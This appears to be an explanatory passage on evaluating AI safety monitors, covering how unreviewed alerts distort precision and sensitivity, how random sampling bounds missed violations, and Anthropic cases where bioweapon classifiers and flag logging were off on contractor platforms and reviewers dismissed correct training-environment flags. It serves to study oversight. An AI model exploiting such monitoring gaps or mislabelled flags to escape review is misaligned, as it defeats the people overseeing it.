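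| Unreviewed alerts | Recorded violations | Apparent precision | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as cleared | 200 | 10% | 33% |
| Counted as confirmed | 1,200 | 60% | 75% |
| Left out, and the reviewed half scaled up | 400 | 20% | 50% |

Counting unreviewed alerts as cleared gives half the true number of violations for the month, while counting them as confirmed gives three times the true number. The overcount arises because the monitor's label replaces the human one on flagged items, where the monitor is wrong 80% of the time. Either rule produces a false trend when the backlog grows or shrinks. Counting unreviewed alerts as cleared also makes the most recent week look better than earlier ones if people are still reviewing its alerts.

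Scaling up works only because the reviewed half was chosen at random. In practice, reviewers sensibly start with the worst-looking alerts. If the top half of the queue contained 350 of the 400 violations, doubling that count would give 700. Without further information, the total number of violations among the flags could be anywhere from 350 to 1,350. Reading 100 of the remaining alerts at random narrows this range a great deal. If five of them are violations, the total is probably between about 370 and 460.

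The database has to distinguish alerts that a person cleared, alerts that someone closed unread, and alerts still awaiting review. It also has to record when no alerts could have arrived. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting responsible also switched off the logging of flags. A chart of alerts from those platforms would have shown zero for eleven months, whether or not there was any misuse.

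After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic cleared more than 1,100 flagged transcripts, 92% of the flags, because of where they came from, without anyone reading them. That is defensible, since testers are supposed to ask alarming questions, but it is still an assumption. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 flagged in exercises, finding no problems in them still allows for about 35 problem transcripts in that group. Even reading every flagged transcript wouldn't reveal what the scan missed in the rest of the 133 million exchanges.

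Even alerts that people review can be mislabelled. Anthropic also runs automated monitors on its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, and a person must review each environment flagged. In spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. That should improve the labels, but it will also raise the monitor's measured precision without any change in the monitor. People could measure the size of this increase by reviewing a random sample of the old dismissals under the new criteria.
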